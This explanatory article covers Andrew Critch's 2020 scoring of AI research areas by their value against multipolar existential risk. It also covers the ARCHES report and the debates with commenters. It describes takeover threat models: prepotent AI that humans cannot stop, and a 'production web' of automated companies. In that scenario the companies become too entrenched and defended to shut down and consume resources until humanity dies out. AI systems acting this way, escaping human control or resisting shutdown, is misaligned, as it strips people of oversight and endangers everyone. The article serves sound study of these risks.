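# The 2020 ranking of AI research areas by their value against multipolar existential risk

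## What the 2020 assessment rated and how its scores work

In November 2020 Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, scored ten areas of artificial intelligence research. He scored them by how helpful further work in each would be in preventing AI from causing human extinction or something morally as bad. The scores reflect his expectation that the hardest of these risks would come from many people, institutions and AI systems interacting with nobody in charge overall, which is known as multipolar risk. He gave preference learning, which teaches machines what people want, 1 out of 10, and interpretability, which makes the reasoning of AI systems legible to people, 8.

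Critch (2020) wrote *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* for students and established researchers who were thinking of changing fields to reduce the risk. He published the post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people working on how to make AI systems do what humans want. He said about half of his reason for writing was a worry that progress on that problem would not be enough.

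The views came out of two years of work on an earlier, longer report. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes how each of 29 research directions might reduce the risk of extinction and how it might backfire. CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020. Its preface disclaims "any particular prioritization" among the 29, and Critch describes the report on his web page as very far from an authoritative or final statement. The November post, which Critch alone signed, does set priorities.

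### The terms

Critch thought that people on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong used "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" almost interchangeably. The scores make little sense to readers who don't distinguish the three terms.

Critch defines *AI existential safety* as preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction or worse. This is slightly broader than the usage in ARCHES, where he and Krueger considered only extinction because people can more easily agree on what it is and that they do not want it. *AI safety* means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, including the risk of a self-driving car hitting a cyclist. Existential safety is therefore an extreme case of AI safety, with its own problems.

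*AI alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Getting it to try is called intent alignment, and getting it to succeed is called impact alignment. A booking program that tries to book the flight its user asked for, but misreads the date, has intent alignment but not impact alignment.

Alignment also has a looser sense, in which AI technology as a whole develops in keeping with human values. Critch set this sense aside, arguing that AI governance already has that task in democracies and that "humanitarian AI governance" would be a clearer name for it. If alignment were meant in the loose sense, work on it would help existential safety almost by definition, and the table's score of 1 for preference learning would look like a mistake. The score is consistent with the narrow sense, since each of a thousand systems could serve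 its own user faithfully while their combined effects harmed everybody.

*AI ethics* covers the principles that developers and systems should follow, and much of its discussion is about cases where people disagree. *AI governance*, the more practical of the two, covers identifying and enforcing norms. Critch's main argument for technical research is based on governance. He wanted computer scientists to start work early on what he called governance demands, meaning social or political pressure for AI to have, or not to have, some effect on society.

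### Counting humans and machines

Each area in the table also carries a label for a social setting. The first word counts the humans and the second counts the AI systems. Critch and Krueger had introduced four such labels for cases of delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines, and Critch's post adds two for problems with no human in them. An everyday example for each:

- Zero/single: a wildlife camera sorts its own photographs, and has to go on recognising foxes after the first snow.
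- Zero/multi: robots in a warehouse learn to get past one another in the aisles.
- Single/single: one person asks one voice assistant to wake her at six.
- Single/multi: one farmer sends out a dozen drones to inspect his fields.
- Multi/single: the tenants of a building share one automatic heating controller and disagree about the temperature.
- Multi/multi: self-driving cars from several makers, each carrying a different passenger, meet at a junction.

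An institution can count as a "single" human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger describe how to decide when this is true as an open research question. Machines count as several systems when each has fast internal connections and comparatively slow connections to the others.

The label records the *simplest* setting to which an area applies, which may not be the setting where it matters most. Interpretability is labeled single/single because one developer can use it to inspect one system, but Critch thought its most important use might be helping rival institutions and nations cooperate.

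### The ten areas and their scores

Two of the areas are labelled zero/single. Out-of-distribution robustness is research on systems that keep working when conditions differ from those in training, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it decides. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, the only area labelled zero/multi, involves training several systems together by trial and error.

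Four areas involve one human and one system: preference learning, interpretability, side-effect minimization, and human-robot interaction. Side-effect minimization is research on how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal. Human-robot interaction is the design of the ways people and machines (usually physical robots) deal with each other.

The remaining areas involve many humans. Fairness research constrains learning systems so that their decisions meet some definition of fairness. Computational social choice develops algorithms for group decisions such as voting or dividing a budget. Accountability research is meant to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do.

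Critch ordered the table from the least to the most socially complex setting. All scores are out of 10.

| Area | Setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
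| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

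No area in the table is labeled single/multi, meaning one human stakeholder delegating to several AI systems, and the post doesn't explain why. Eight of the 29 directions in ARCHES concern this setting. Someone who wanted to work on how one company should oversee its several AI systems would therefore find relevant directions in ARCHES but no score for them in the table.

### What each column measures

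Helpfulness is the column readers argued about, so Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, covered only that column when he summarised the table in a comment under Critch's post. The score depends on what services research in an area is likely to make possible, and on whether those services will help existential safety when the people using the results are not all well-meaning. If Critch expected companies to use an advance mainly in products that make the world more dangerous, he lowered the score, however good the researcher's motives. A low score therefore does not rule out a careful person doing something useful in the field.

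Because one score covers both good and bad uses, a 3 might mean that an area has little effect on existential safety either way, or that it has large effects that partly cancel. The table doesn't distinguish between these cases. Agent foundations is an example of the second, as a reader posting under the name Raemon noticed with some surprise. The scale also doesn't go below zero, so it has no obvious place for an area that does harm on balance.

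Educational value measures how much more effective a researcher already concerned with existential safety might become by learning an area or contributing to it. It does not count teaching the subject to others. An area's educational value can be very different from its helpfulness, so a student could sensibly read in one area and publish in another. Accountability ties for the highest helpfulness but has the lowest educational value, because so little technical work existed to learn from. Agent foundations has the highest educational value and a helpfulness of 3.

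The neglect scores measure the gap between the technical progress an area has made and the progress Critch thought necessary, rather than how few people work in it. He warned that they do not track what he called "buzz". Popularity matters only indirectly, as a sign that progress may follow. So counting papers cannot confirm or refute a neglect score. A field can produce thousands of papers and still be far from what is needed, if the papers address other questions or the need is very large.

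Human-robot interaction was hard to score for neglect. It was an established and active field in 2020, but Critch hoped that most AI researchers would eventually move into it, and it was still far smaller than that. He therefore gave it neglect scores of 5, 4 and 3 for the three years. He also offered a second set of scores, 4, 3 and 2, for readers who care about getting into a small field early.

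The 2015 scores are retrospective and the 2030 scores are forecasts. Every area's neglect score falls from each date to the next, so Critch expected technical progress to outpace any growth in the need for it. He put preference learning and multi-agent reinforcement learning at 0 by 2030, which by his definition means no shortfall in technical progress. That is a stronger claim than saying that many people will be working on them. Testing the forecast would require agreement on how much progress is enough, which the post doesn't specify.

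### Some arithmetic on the table

Critch wrote that the rows are ordered roughly from less to more important and neglected existential safety problems. He calculated no averages, but the mean helpfulness score from his figures is 2.0 for the three areas with no human in the setting, 4.75 for the four with one human, and 7.0 for the three with many.

Interpretability is the clear exception to this rise. It scores 8, the same as accountability at the far end of the table, while the other single-human areas average about 3.7. There are only ten areas and Critch scored them all, so the pattern describes his outlook and is not independent evidence for it.

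Neglect scores do not rise in the same way. The 2020 scores average 5.0, 4.0 and 5.0 for the same three groups, and the two most neglected areas, agent foundations and accountability, are near opposite ends of the table. Critch may have meant that the problems were neglected rather than the fields, in which case his remark would still hold.

The post gives no rule for combining the columns. A reader choosing a field might want one, since an area could be helpful but already well advanced. The simplest candidate is to multiply helpfulness by 2020 neglect, which puts accountability first with 56, interpretability second with 48 and computational social choice third with 35. Agent foundations and human-robot interaction tie at 24, followed by side-effect minimization at 20, fairness at 18, multi-agent reinforcement learning at 8, robustness at 3 and preference learning at 1.

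This raises agent foundations the most, from seventh place on helpfulness alone to joint fourth. Fairness drops from joint fourth to seventh. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, robustness and preference learning take the bottom three places in both rankings.

The ranking also depends on which year's neglect scores are used. A doctoral student starting in 2020 would do much of her work nearer to 2030. With the 2030 neglect scores, interpretability falls from 48 to 16, level with side-effect minimization and behind accountability (40), social choice (28), agent foundations (21) and human-robot interaction (18).

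These products deserve little weight. Multiplying treats an 8 as exactly twice a 4, but subjective scores aren't that precise. It may also count the amount of existing work twice, because Critch sometimes defended a helpfulness score by what further contributions would do "on the margin", which already depends on how much others have done.

### Critch's own caveats

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said that he spoke for no institution. He wrote with essentially zero deference to other researchers' judgement, which he acknowledged was unusual in academic work, possibly rude, and likely to make the results more erratic. He hoped that an unpolished statement of his views would make others less inhibited about giving theirs. He also disclaimed expertise in science, technology and society studies, which examines how technology and social life shape each other. This lack of expertise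 is a limitation because the ranking relies heavily on guesses about how companies and governments will use research.

Critch rated areas, which he defined as topics on which groups of people already work and publish. The post doesn't rate directions, meaning ways in which research could change or improve, though it sometimes recommends them. He found intent alignment interesting but left it out because he saw too little public technical writing on it to criticise. Corrigibility, which means that a system lets its makers correct it or shut it down, is one of the 29 directions in ARCHES and also has no row in the table. Critch declined to judge individual researchers, and he considered only research papers, leaving out legislation, books and films that he thought also mattered to existential safety.

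## The picture of risk behind the scores

Critch gave his reasons for the scores in stages, over about ten months. ARCHES supplied the concepts in May 2020. Later that year, in a podcast interview about ARCHES, he said what he expected companies to do. The interview is *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. When the scores came out in November 2020 and readers argued about them, Critch had not yet published any concrete story of how humanity might die out. He published stories that illustrate the scores in March 2021.

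The scores rest on one premise about where the risk comes from and another about how technical research can reduce it.

### AI that humans could not stop

Critch and Krueger built ARCHES around a property they called *prepotence*. AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if humans could not then stop or reverse the change. The second condition requires that humans would fail even if they all agreed to stop the technology. Steering its effects in another direction does not count as stopping them.

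In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gave an example that meets only the condition about size. An AI salesman that covered the world's roofs with cheap solar panels might nearly end fossil fuel use and change how states deal with one another, but people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

Critch and Krueger described three abilities that might make a system prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, copy itself and consume resources too quickly for people to respond, or persuade nations to give up control of what they own. None of these requires superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A virus can kill a much smarter animal because it only has to get past the immune system. Critch wanted researchers to deal with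 the least capable technology that could be fatal, and worried that focusing on superintelligence would make them wait.

Losing control of the planet would not by itself kill anyone, but Critch and Krueger give a reason to expect extinction to follow, which they call the human fragility argument. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, whereas engineers can already build machines that work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore leave it fit for machines but unfit for people. Critch and Krueger compare the result of deploying an arbitrary prepotent system to landing on an arbitrary planet.

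The comparison applies only to an "arbitrary" system. Developers would not pick a system at random, and most of them would prefer to survive. Critch and Krueger accept this and say that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety beforehand, but they did not estimate how much would be enough. They cite conflicting research on hazardous organisations. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" predicts that complex, tightly connected systems will fail by default, while other studies describe well-managed organisations that ran dangerous systems for decades without incident.

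Critch said more bluntly in the interview that humanity should never make prepotent AI. He argued that people can correct their mistakes only while they still have control. Climate change is dangerous, but people could stop causing it if everyone agreed to, and he did not want to give up that kind of option.

### Why many people and many systems

In ARCHES, an "AI system" can be any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or have the same owner. A whole economy of machines could therefore be prepotent even if each machine were easy to switch off.

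Critch and Krueger give a smaller example. One group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning projects online and lacks an ability it would need to become prepotent. Another group publishes an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system finds it and gains the missing ability. Neither group intends to build a prepotent system, and nobody takes responsibility for making it safe. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that the most likely risks were mostly of this uncoordinated kind, and that he did not yet know how to solve them.

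Critch and Krueger use delegation to describe how people and machines would become entangled in this way. Anyone who hands over a task also hands over some control, and delegating well takes three abilities. The person must be able to understand what the system can and will do (comprehension), tell it what to do (instruction), and take the task back if the other two fail (control).

Each of these gets harder when more people are involved. If a committee oversees a system, it isn't obvious whether it's enough for each member to understand it, or whether they must also be able to discuss it productively. Members may also want different things. Critch's example was a 1% chance of dying in exchange for a doubled lifespan, which some people would accept and others would refuse. He thought the usual picture of alignment, with "humanity" as one big agent and "AI" as another, hides such disagreements.

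Critch and Krueger doubted that the simple case of one person and one powerful system could last. Their *multiplicity thesis* is that once someone can delegate effectively to such a system, other people will soon have reasons to demand a share of control over it or to copy it. Outsiders will want a say because the system affects them. The creators may disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected it to work and so never discussed it. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to reproduce what they have seen.

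This leaves open whether anyone needs to prepare technically for a world of many owners and many systems, since people might manage it with treaties and institutions. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in support of the optimistic view. Countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They support the pessimistic view with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock-market fall caused by competing traders' use of algorithms. The crash is closer to the risk Critch had in mind because it came from unexpected interactions, whereas the treaty dealt with a harm scientists had already identified.

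Critch and Krueger did not say which view was right, but they made the value judgement that it is wise to think in technical detail about many-owner, many-system problems before the world becomes unstable and needs the solutions. The November scores depend on the stronger claim that work on the simple case would do little good by comparison. Critch had to believe this to put preference learning at 1 and computational social choice at 7, and his reasons come from his view of commercial incentives.

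### Externalities and what companies will fix

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that existential risk was most likely to come through externalities, meaning harms to people other than a system's user or owner. In his example, Alice gets to work on time by driving, and the harm from her exhaust is spread so thinly over everyone that her own share is negligible. She therefore has a reason to drive even when the total harm exceeds her benefit.

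Countries that burn fossil fuels face the same problem, because a country that gives them up early falls behind the others for a few years. Critch called this a big prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. AI systems with different designers and owners could together do similar damage.

Critch expected such harms to persist because responsibility for them is diffuse. He compared them to the case of a patient who sees a neurologist and then receives a large bill because nobody had obtained the insurer's approval. The patient could have called the insurer, the clinic's administrator could have requested approval, and the doctor could have noticed it was missing, though none of them wanted the patient to go without care. Critch thought the public would hold AI companies to account for failures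 that were clearly theirs, and that the fatal failures would be those for which companies, industries or governments shared responsibility. He also thought these failures were technically harder to prevent, since rules that keep a decentralised group of systems within limits are more difficult to specify than rules for one system.

His forecast of what industry would solve on its own corresponds closely to the scores:

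- Companies already had strong reasons to work on robustness and on getting one system to do what one customer wants. A self-driving car that fails in the rain is a bad product, and so is an assistant that ignores its user.
- Transparency, fairness and accountability were not yet profitable in 2020, but he hoped that a second wave of commercial interest would reach them, perhaps within ten years.
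- Companies would go on neglecting cooperation between AI systems that belong to rival institutions, especially across borders. One country can impose a common rule on Uber's and Waymo's cars, but no regulator can do the same for the world.

His evidence for this was informal. He inferred that transparency was not yet profitable from the lack of advertisements for "transparency engineers", and from not knowing of any large company that had beaten its competitors with better tools for seeing inside its models. The forecast also depends on market pressure making companies fix a misaligned product before it does irreversible harm. Several commenters on the November post doubted that this would happen.

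Critch also ranked single/single work low because of timing. A company can't sell a powerful AI system that it can't direct. Once researchers solve that problem, companies release the technology, and no time is left to work out how multiple such systems can coexist safely. He noted that alignment researchers had long said the same about other AI research, which they feared would produce capable systems before anyone knew how to align them.

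He granted that single/single research might supply materials for the larger task, just as someone planning a house might first find out whether clay or wood holds up better. He called that position reasonable but still thought the larger task was more urgent.

### The production web

In the comments under the November post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked Critch what he saw as the biggest risks once single/single alignment was solved. Critch replied by pointing to a new post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Its main story is about what he calls the production web.

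Competing software companies sell an AI assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, trade more and more among themselves, until as a group they need nothing from other companies. They retire their human staff on generous terms and switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators with little to audit. People enjoy plenty of cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend too heavily on the companies to shut them down, and the facilities are too well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such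 as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells two other versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the other, some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract more of the business, and the stricter ones either relax their rules or decline. All three versions end the same way because companies are under the same competitive pressure to produce. Critch calls this pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out its steps. An everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will probably rejoin the others.

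If Critch is right about the pattern, correcting or closing one company would not be enough, since another would take over its role. He suggested giving all the agents strong preferences against the marginalisation or extinction of humans. He also suggested reducing competitive pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He thought both approaches were valuable and arguably necessary. One of the main disputes between Critch and his critics is whether the production web could arise at all if every AI system served its users faithfully.

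The idea predates 2021. ARCHES briefly sketches autonomous corporations that run an economy without people, and the blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for something similar in 2016. Critch evidently had this kind of future in mind when he chose the scores, though he didn't describe it beside them. In a reply to another commenter, he said that harmful processes of this type made up most of the probability he gave to human extinction from advanced AI. The story makes this opinion easier to examine but doesn't show how likely such a future is.

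### Governance demands

Critch's other premise was that technical research could help existential safety mainly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling" governance demands that would arise over the following 10 to 30 years. His examples of these social and political demands are that AI should be fair, should not degrade civic integrity, and should not lead to human extinction. He saw Twitter's policy on civic integrity as a response to such pressure from the company's employees and the public.

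Anticipating a demand means working out what people will want from AI before they press for it, and starting early on the technical problem. Legitimizing it means getting people to widely accept that companies can meet the demand and that it may become a legal or professional standard. Researchers do this by publishing methods that work. A company fulfills the demand by putting such a method into use, which may require breaking ranks with its competitors. This legitimizes the demand further, because other companies then find it harder to say that meeting it is impossible.

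Critch contrasts governance demand with consumer demand, which a company satisfies by giving customers a better product. When a company meets a governance demand, it also produces evidence that the rest of its industry could do the same, which legislators and professional bodies can use.

Suppose that a parliament wants to require banks to explain accurately why a program refused someone a loan. If researchers are ten years from a method for doing this, banks can easily claim, sincerely or not, that compliance is impossible. Their claim is weaker if the method is one year away, and weaker still if it already exists, although Critch acknowledged that they might make it even then. On this view, a researcher who starts nine years early can change what the parliament is able to pass without speaking to a politician. Critch considered this the most important kind of work a computer scientist could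 do for existential safety.

He added a rule that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even if doing so would win more support for a demand. The method depends on people believing experts who say that something is feasible. If experts overstate their results, people will trust their assurances less the next time, even when those assurances are true.

The theory assumes that a lack of technical solutions often holds regulation back. Koen Holtman, a commenter who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, disagreed. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and quality assurance, including for diagnostic equipment that contains AI. They can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could apply the same measures to other powerful AI systems without any new research, and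 he therefore rated interpretability, fairness and accountability lower.

His argument is strong for rules about how companies work. It is weaker for rules about how the finished system behaves, because an auditor can't check that a system is fair without some way to measure fairness. The theory therefore seems to hold for only some demands, and researchers would need to know which.

A reader posting as William_S asked for more detailed examples of demands that might be important in future and that a lack of research would hold up. The post needed them, because a researcher can't work out what to build from a demand as general as "AI should not cause extinction". Another reader, adamShimi, suggested adding "creating" to Critch's list of verbs, since technical researchers sometimes uncover a problem that nobody had thought of regulating. In those cases they would be starting the political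 pressure as well as preparing for it.

Daniel Filan objected that Critch seemed too favourable to governance demands in general. He argued that some are unjust or ineffective, as when established companies capture their regulator and obtain rules that keep out competitors. Critch disputed parts of Filan's analysis but agreed with his conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. This makes the theory harder to apply, because a researcher has to judge whether a demand deserves to succeed as well as whether it will arise.

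### The two questions

Critch gives no formula for his helpfulness scores, but most of them follow from who will use an area's results first and whether those results will strengthen society's ability to govern AI faster than they speed up its deployment.

Critch expected the first users of robustness and preference learning to be companies that wanted to release products sooner, and he saw little gain for governance, so both areas score 1. He expected companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning to run fleets of fast-moving machines, and gave it 2. Companies will use interpretability too, but it can also help outsiders hold them to account and help rival states reach agreements, so it scores 8. Computational social choice scores 7 and accountability scores 8 because he saw their main use as governing AI.

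Human-robot interaction fits the questions less well. Its score of 6 depends mostly on the field's effect on its researchers, who regularly have to think about real people and what might hurt them.

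## Preference learning and robustness, rated 1 out of 10

Preference learning is research on how a machine can learn what people want in a form it can act on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the best-known version, people choose the output they prefer from each pair a system produces. A program then fits a *reward function*, which scores every output so that preferred outputs tend to score higher. The developers train the system by trial and error to produce high-scoring outputs.

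Suppose a program writes two summaries of a news article, and 75 out of 100 people prefer summary A to summary B. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers A at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the summaries' rewards. For this to equal 0.75, A's reward must exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.1. A reward function trained on thousands of such comparisons can score summaries that nobody has rated, so developers don't need a person to judge every attempt. However, the function learns what the raters approve of, which may not be what is good. If they can't spot an invented quotation, a summary containing one may score well.

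Out-of-distribution robustness means a system stays reliable when conditions differ from those in training. A program that learned to find tumours in one hospital's scans may fail at another hospital with a different scanner. Researchers try to make it work on the new scans, or at least flag them as unfamiliar and refer them to a doctor. Critch counted changes from training to testing, from testing to deployment, and from a controlled trial to general use.

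Critch defended the two helpfulness scores of 1 with nearly the same argument.

### The argument that progress speeds deployment

The argument starts from Critch's forecast that companies will fund both kinds of research anyway, because both improve products. He expected companies to use preference learning mostly to model consumers just well enough to sell them things and get them to click on advertisements, and to use advances in robustness mostly to deploy more AI sooner. Earlier deployment leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about how people may use the technology, and Critch thought society needed that time.

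Critch also complained that people in robustness research rarely think at length about society and human values. He thought this made them "collectively blind" to the effects of the technologies they were helping to build. The best exception he could find was a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*, which had only eight citations when Critch wrote. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF, found the complaint plausible but asked what harm Critch had in mind. He also asked how it affected the value of the field's results, as opposed to the value of spending time with its researchers. Critch didn't answer this. The complaint seems a better reason for the modest educational score of 4 than for the low helpfulness score.

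Critch extended the argument to alignment research as a whole, which he called "generally unhelpful to existential safety, for the same reasons". He knew that many readers of the Alignment Forum would disagree, and he explained his worry by comparing it to one he'd had in 2011. That year, after thinking for some months about a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, he came to believe that deep learning would take off and, unlike Ng, that this would create a need for a lot of alignment work. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, partly to build a community that would think more critically about the future. By 2020 he expected alignment itself to take off and create a need for what he called "AI civility". Many alignment researchers thought it was too soon to work on that, just as AI researchers had once thought about alignment.

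Critch considered two ways alignment research might still reduce existential risk, and objected to both. First, researchers might use the alignment of one system with one person as a metaphor for aligning AI's global effects with human survival. He thought the metaphor left out interactions among many agents, which he believed produce the risks that are hardest to resolve. Second, someone might build powerful aligned systems specifically to govern AI and make the world safer. Critch said this was essentially a plan to take over the world in the name of safety, and that nobody should encourage lots of people to attempt it.

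Christiano also opposed taking over the world but thought Critch had made "a bit of a leap". Aligned systems might, for example, help people negotiate and draft agreements. If so, alignment research would shorten the time available for making treaties but also help people make them faster, so the net effect could go either way.

### Two models of when companies release

Christiano suspected that the argument depended on an unstated assumption about how companies decide when to release a product. Under a *threshold model*, a company releases a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so better research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. Christiano proposed a *trade-off model*, in which a company adds up qualities such as reliability and speed and releases the system when the total is high enough.

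Critch confirmed that he was "more or less" assuming the threshold model. He thought reliability mattered so much more than other factors in real deployment decisions that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. He expected slower progress on robustness to delay the most important AI systems much more than it would improve their quality or safety at release.

Suppose that a system's reliability after t years will be 60 + 10t points and its speed will be 40 + 10t points. Suppose also that a research advance adds 10 points to reliability at every date.

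If the company requires a reliability of 90, the advance lets it release the system in year 2 instead of year 3. If it instead requires reliability and speed to add up to 160, the advance moves release only from year 3 to year 2.5, while reliability at release rises from 90 to 95 and speed falls from 70 to 65. In the second case, the company has used the advance partly to release earlier and partly to sell a more reliable product.

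In intermediate cases, if reliability counts *w* times as much as speed in the company's total, the advance brings release forward by w/(w + 1) years and raises reliability at release by 10/(w + 1) points.

| What the company requires | Release year | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of at least 90 | 3 → 2 | 90 → 90 | 70 → 60 |
| Four times reliability, plus speed, of at least 430 | 3 → 2.2 | 90 → 92 | 70 → 62 |
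| Reliability plus speed of at least 160 | 3 → 2.5 | 90 → 95 | 70 → 65 |

As *w* grows, the trade-off model approaches the threshold model. Critch and Christiano therefore disagreed about the empirical question of how much weight companies give to reliability. Release still comes earlier in every row of the trade-off model, which was Critch's worry, but the model adds a benefit to weigh against it. Whether five points of reliability are worth half a year of preparation depends on how each affects the risk, which neither of them estimated.

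Both models also leave reliability undefined. A company will measure whether its product serves its customers, but it may not measure harm to everyone else. Greater reliability by the company's measure might then do little to reduce the externalities that Critch expected to cause the worst failures.

Critch claimed only that robustness research had little direct value for humanity's long-term fate. He said he wasn't advocating fear of it on the grounds that it "shortens timelines", meaning that it brings powerful AI closer. His rating of 1 therefore seems to mean that the research does little good, not that it does great harm. He relied more on harm in rating alignment and preference learning, where one specific reason he gave for why the work doesn't help was that it leaves less time for treaties.

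Christiano identified another disagreement about robustness that he thought might be the central one. Critch had written that the field could eventually help answer a question about society: if people have safely done something 1,000 times in a controlled setting, such as handing a task to an AI system, how can they know it will be safe 1,000,000 times while the setting changes? Christiano replied that this was basically the goal of robustness research, since developers can test for a property only during training but need to know that the system will keep it afterwards. A score of 1 implied that Critch thought either that this was the easy part of the problem or that the field made no real progress on it. Christiano believed many people had the opposite intuition, and expected much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if it had appeared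 in training.

### Whether companies will do enough by themselves

Christiano defended alignment research mainly by arguing that AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Fewer systems will do this if developers can better control what their systems try to do. This argument differed from the two routes Critch had considered. Christiano called it "a direct path for impact" and asked which step Critch rejected. Critch might think that developers would gain the necessary control anyway, that they wouldn't deploy systems until they had it, or that other risks mattered more.

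Critch's reply addressed reliability and deployment, not this question. His other comments suggest that he held all three views to some degree. He expected commercial pressure to produce the control, assumed that companies would wait for it, and put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Misalignment could still be a serious risk under that estimate, so the estimate can justify a score of 1 only if commercial pressure removes most of that risk.

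Nisan, another commenter, doubted that it would, because companies have an incentive to deploy systems with "slipshod" alignment that is good enough to sell but not to prevent a disaster. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim if alignment were so easy that any product that passed internal review and didn't immediately attract lawsuits would also be safe enough not to end the world. This objection can hold even if the threshold model is correct, because a company may apply its threshold strictly but will choose one that protects its business, which may be far too low to protect everyone else.

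Nisan also based an objection on Critch's own theory of governance demands. If better alignment techniques exist, Nisan argued, governments and the public can more easily insist that companies stop selling products that do things "literally no one wants". Alignment research would then raise the threshold companies must reach as well as helping them reach it. Critch argued that fairness research works this way, and he didn't explain why alignment research couldn't.

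Daniel Filan thought Critch had overlooked the most plausible route from alignment to safety. Filan argued that people will want powerful AI, either for its direct uses or to help regulate other AI, and that alignment would let them build it without endangering humanity. He cited arguments, which he associated with Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that it is difficult both to specify the right objective and to get a system to adopt it, and that failure could be catastrophic. Anyone who accepts these arguments should regard alignment as necessary for existential safety but not sufficient. Critch argued mostly that it was not sufficient, and Filan agreed. Additional work on a necessary step can still deserve a low score if somebody else will certainly complete that step, so Filan's objection also depends on how far one trusts companies to solve alignment.

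### Whether governance needs preference learning

Other readers argued that the areas Critch rated highly could not succeed without the one he rated lowest. Nisan's example was an AI system that helps two people write a contract for their mutual benefit, within a policy written by a third person. The contract would be incomplete, meaning it wouldn't cover every situation in advance. Nisan argued that developers must first know how to build a system that does what a single person wants, and that slipshod alignment might not be enough.

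Rohin Shah made a similar argument about regulation. He described preference learning as closely related to what he called the *specification problem*, which is how to provide a training signal that rewards the behaviour people want. Developers can have the system imitate examples, learn from comparisons or learn from corrections. Shah expected most governance demands to take the form "please make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is a vague phrase in ordinary language, such as "fairness".

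He thought developers could respond to such a demand in three steps:

1. They work out which behaviours satisfy P and which do not.
2. They use a solution to the specification problem to train the system to behave in the ways that satisfy P.
3. They use methods from robustness research to ensure that it satisfies P in all situations, including ones that didn't occur in training.

Shah expected this to work within a decade for some demands, such as the demand that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. He thought the two areas Critch scored lowest were among the best ways to do what Critch most wanted from computer scientists.

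Shah's reply is strong because he accepts Critch's theory of how research helps. He was careful not to overstate how much of the field it covers. Of the six papers that Critch listed as good examples of preference learning, Shah counted four as clear work on the specification problem. He was less enthusiastic about one of the other two, on which he was first author, because it was mostly about learning preferences. The reply also depends on citizens and regulators agreeing on a definition of fairness before a training method can teach a system to follow it. Critch might also have answered that companies would develop the training methods anyway, as they did with RLHF.

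In a related comment on fairness and social choice, William_S said that people's exact views on fairness probably have no simple mathematical form, so he expected AI systems to have to learn them. He also asked whether Critch's scepticism covered research on what people would want after long reflection, which differs from modelling what they will click on. An AI system that could capture such preferences might help solve many of the other problems. William_S still saw reasons to work on those problems directly, since people might need some answers before AI can help, and might want to check the answers it gives. He was willing to believe that commercial incentives would produce the necessary progress in preference learning.

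### RLHF after 2020

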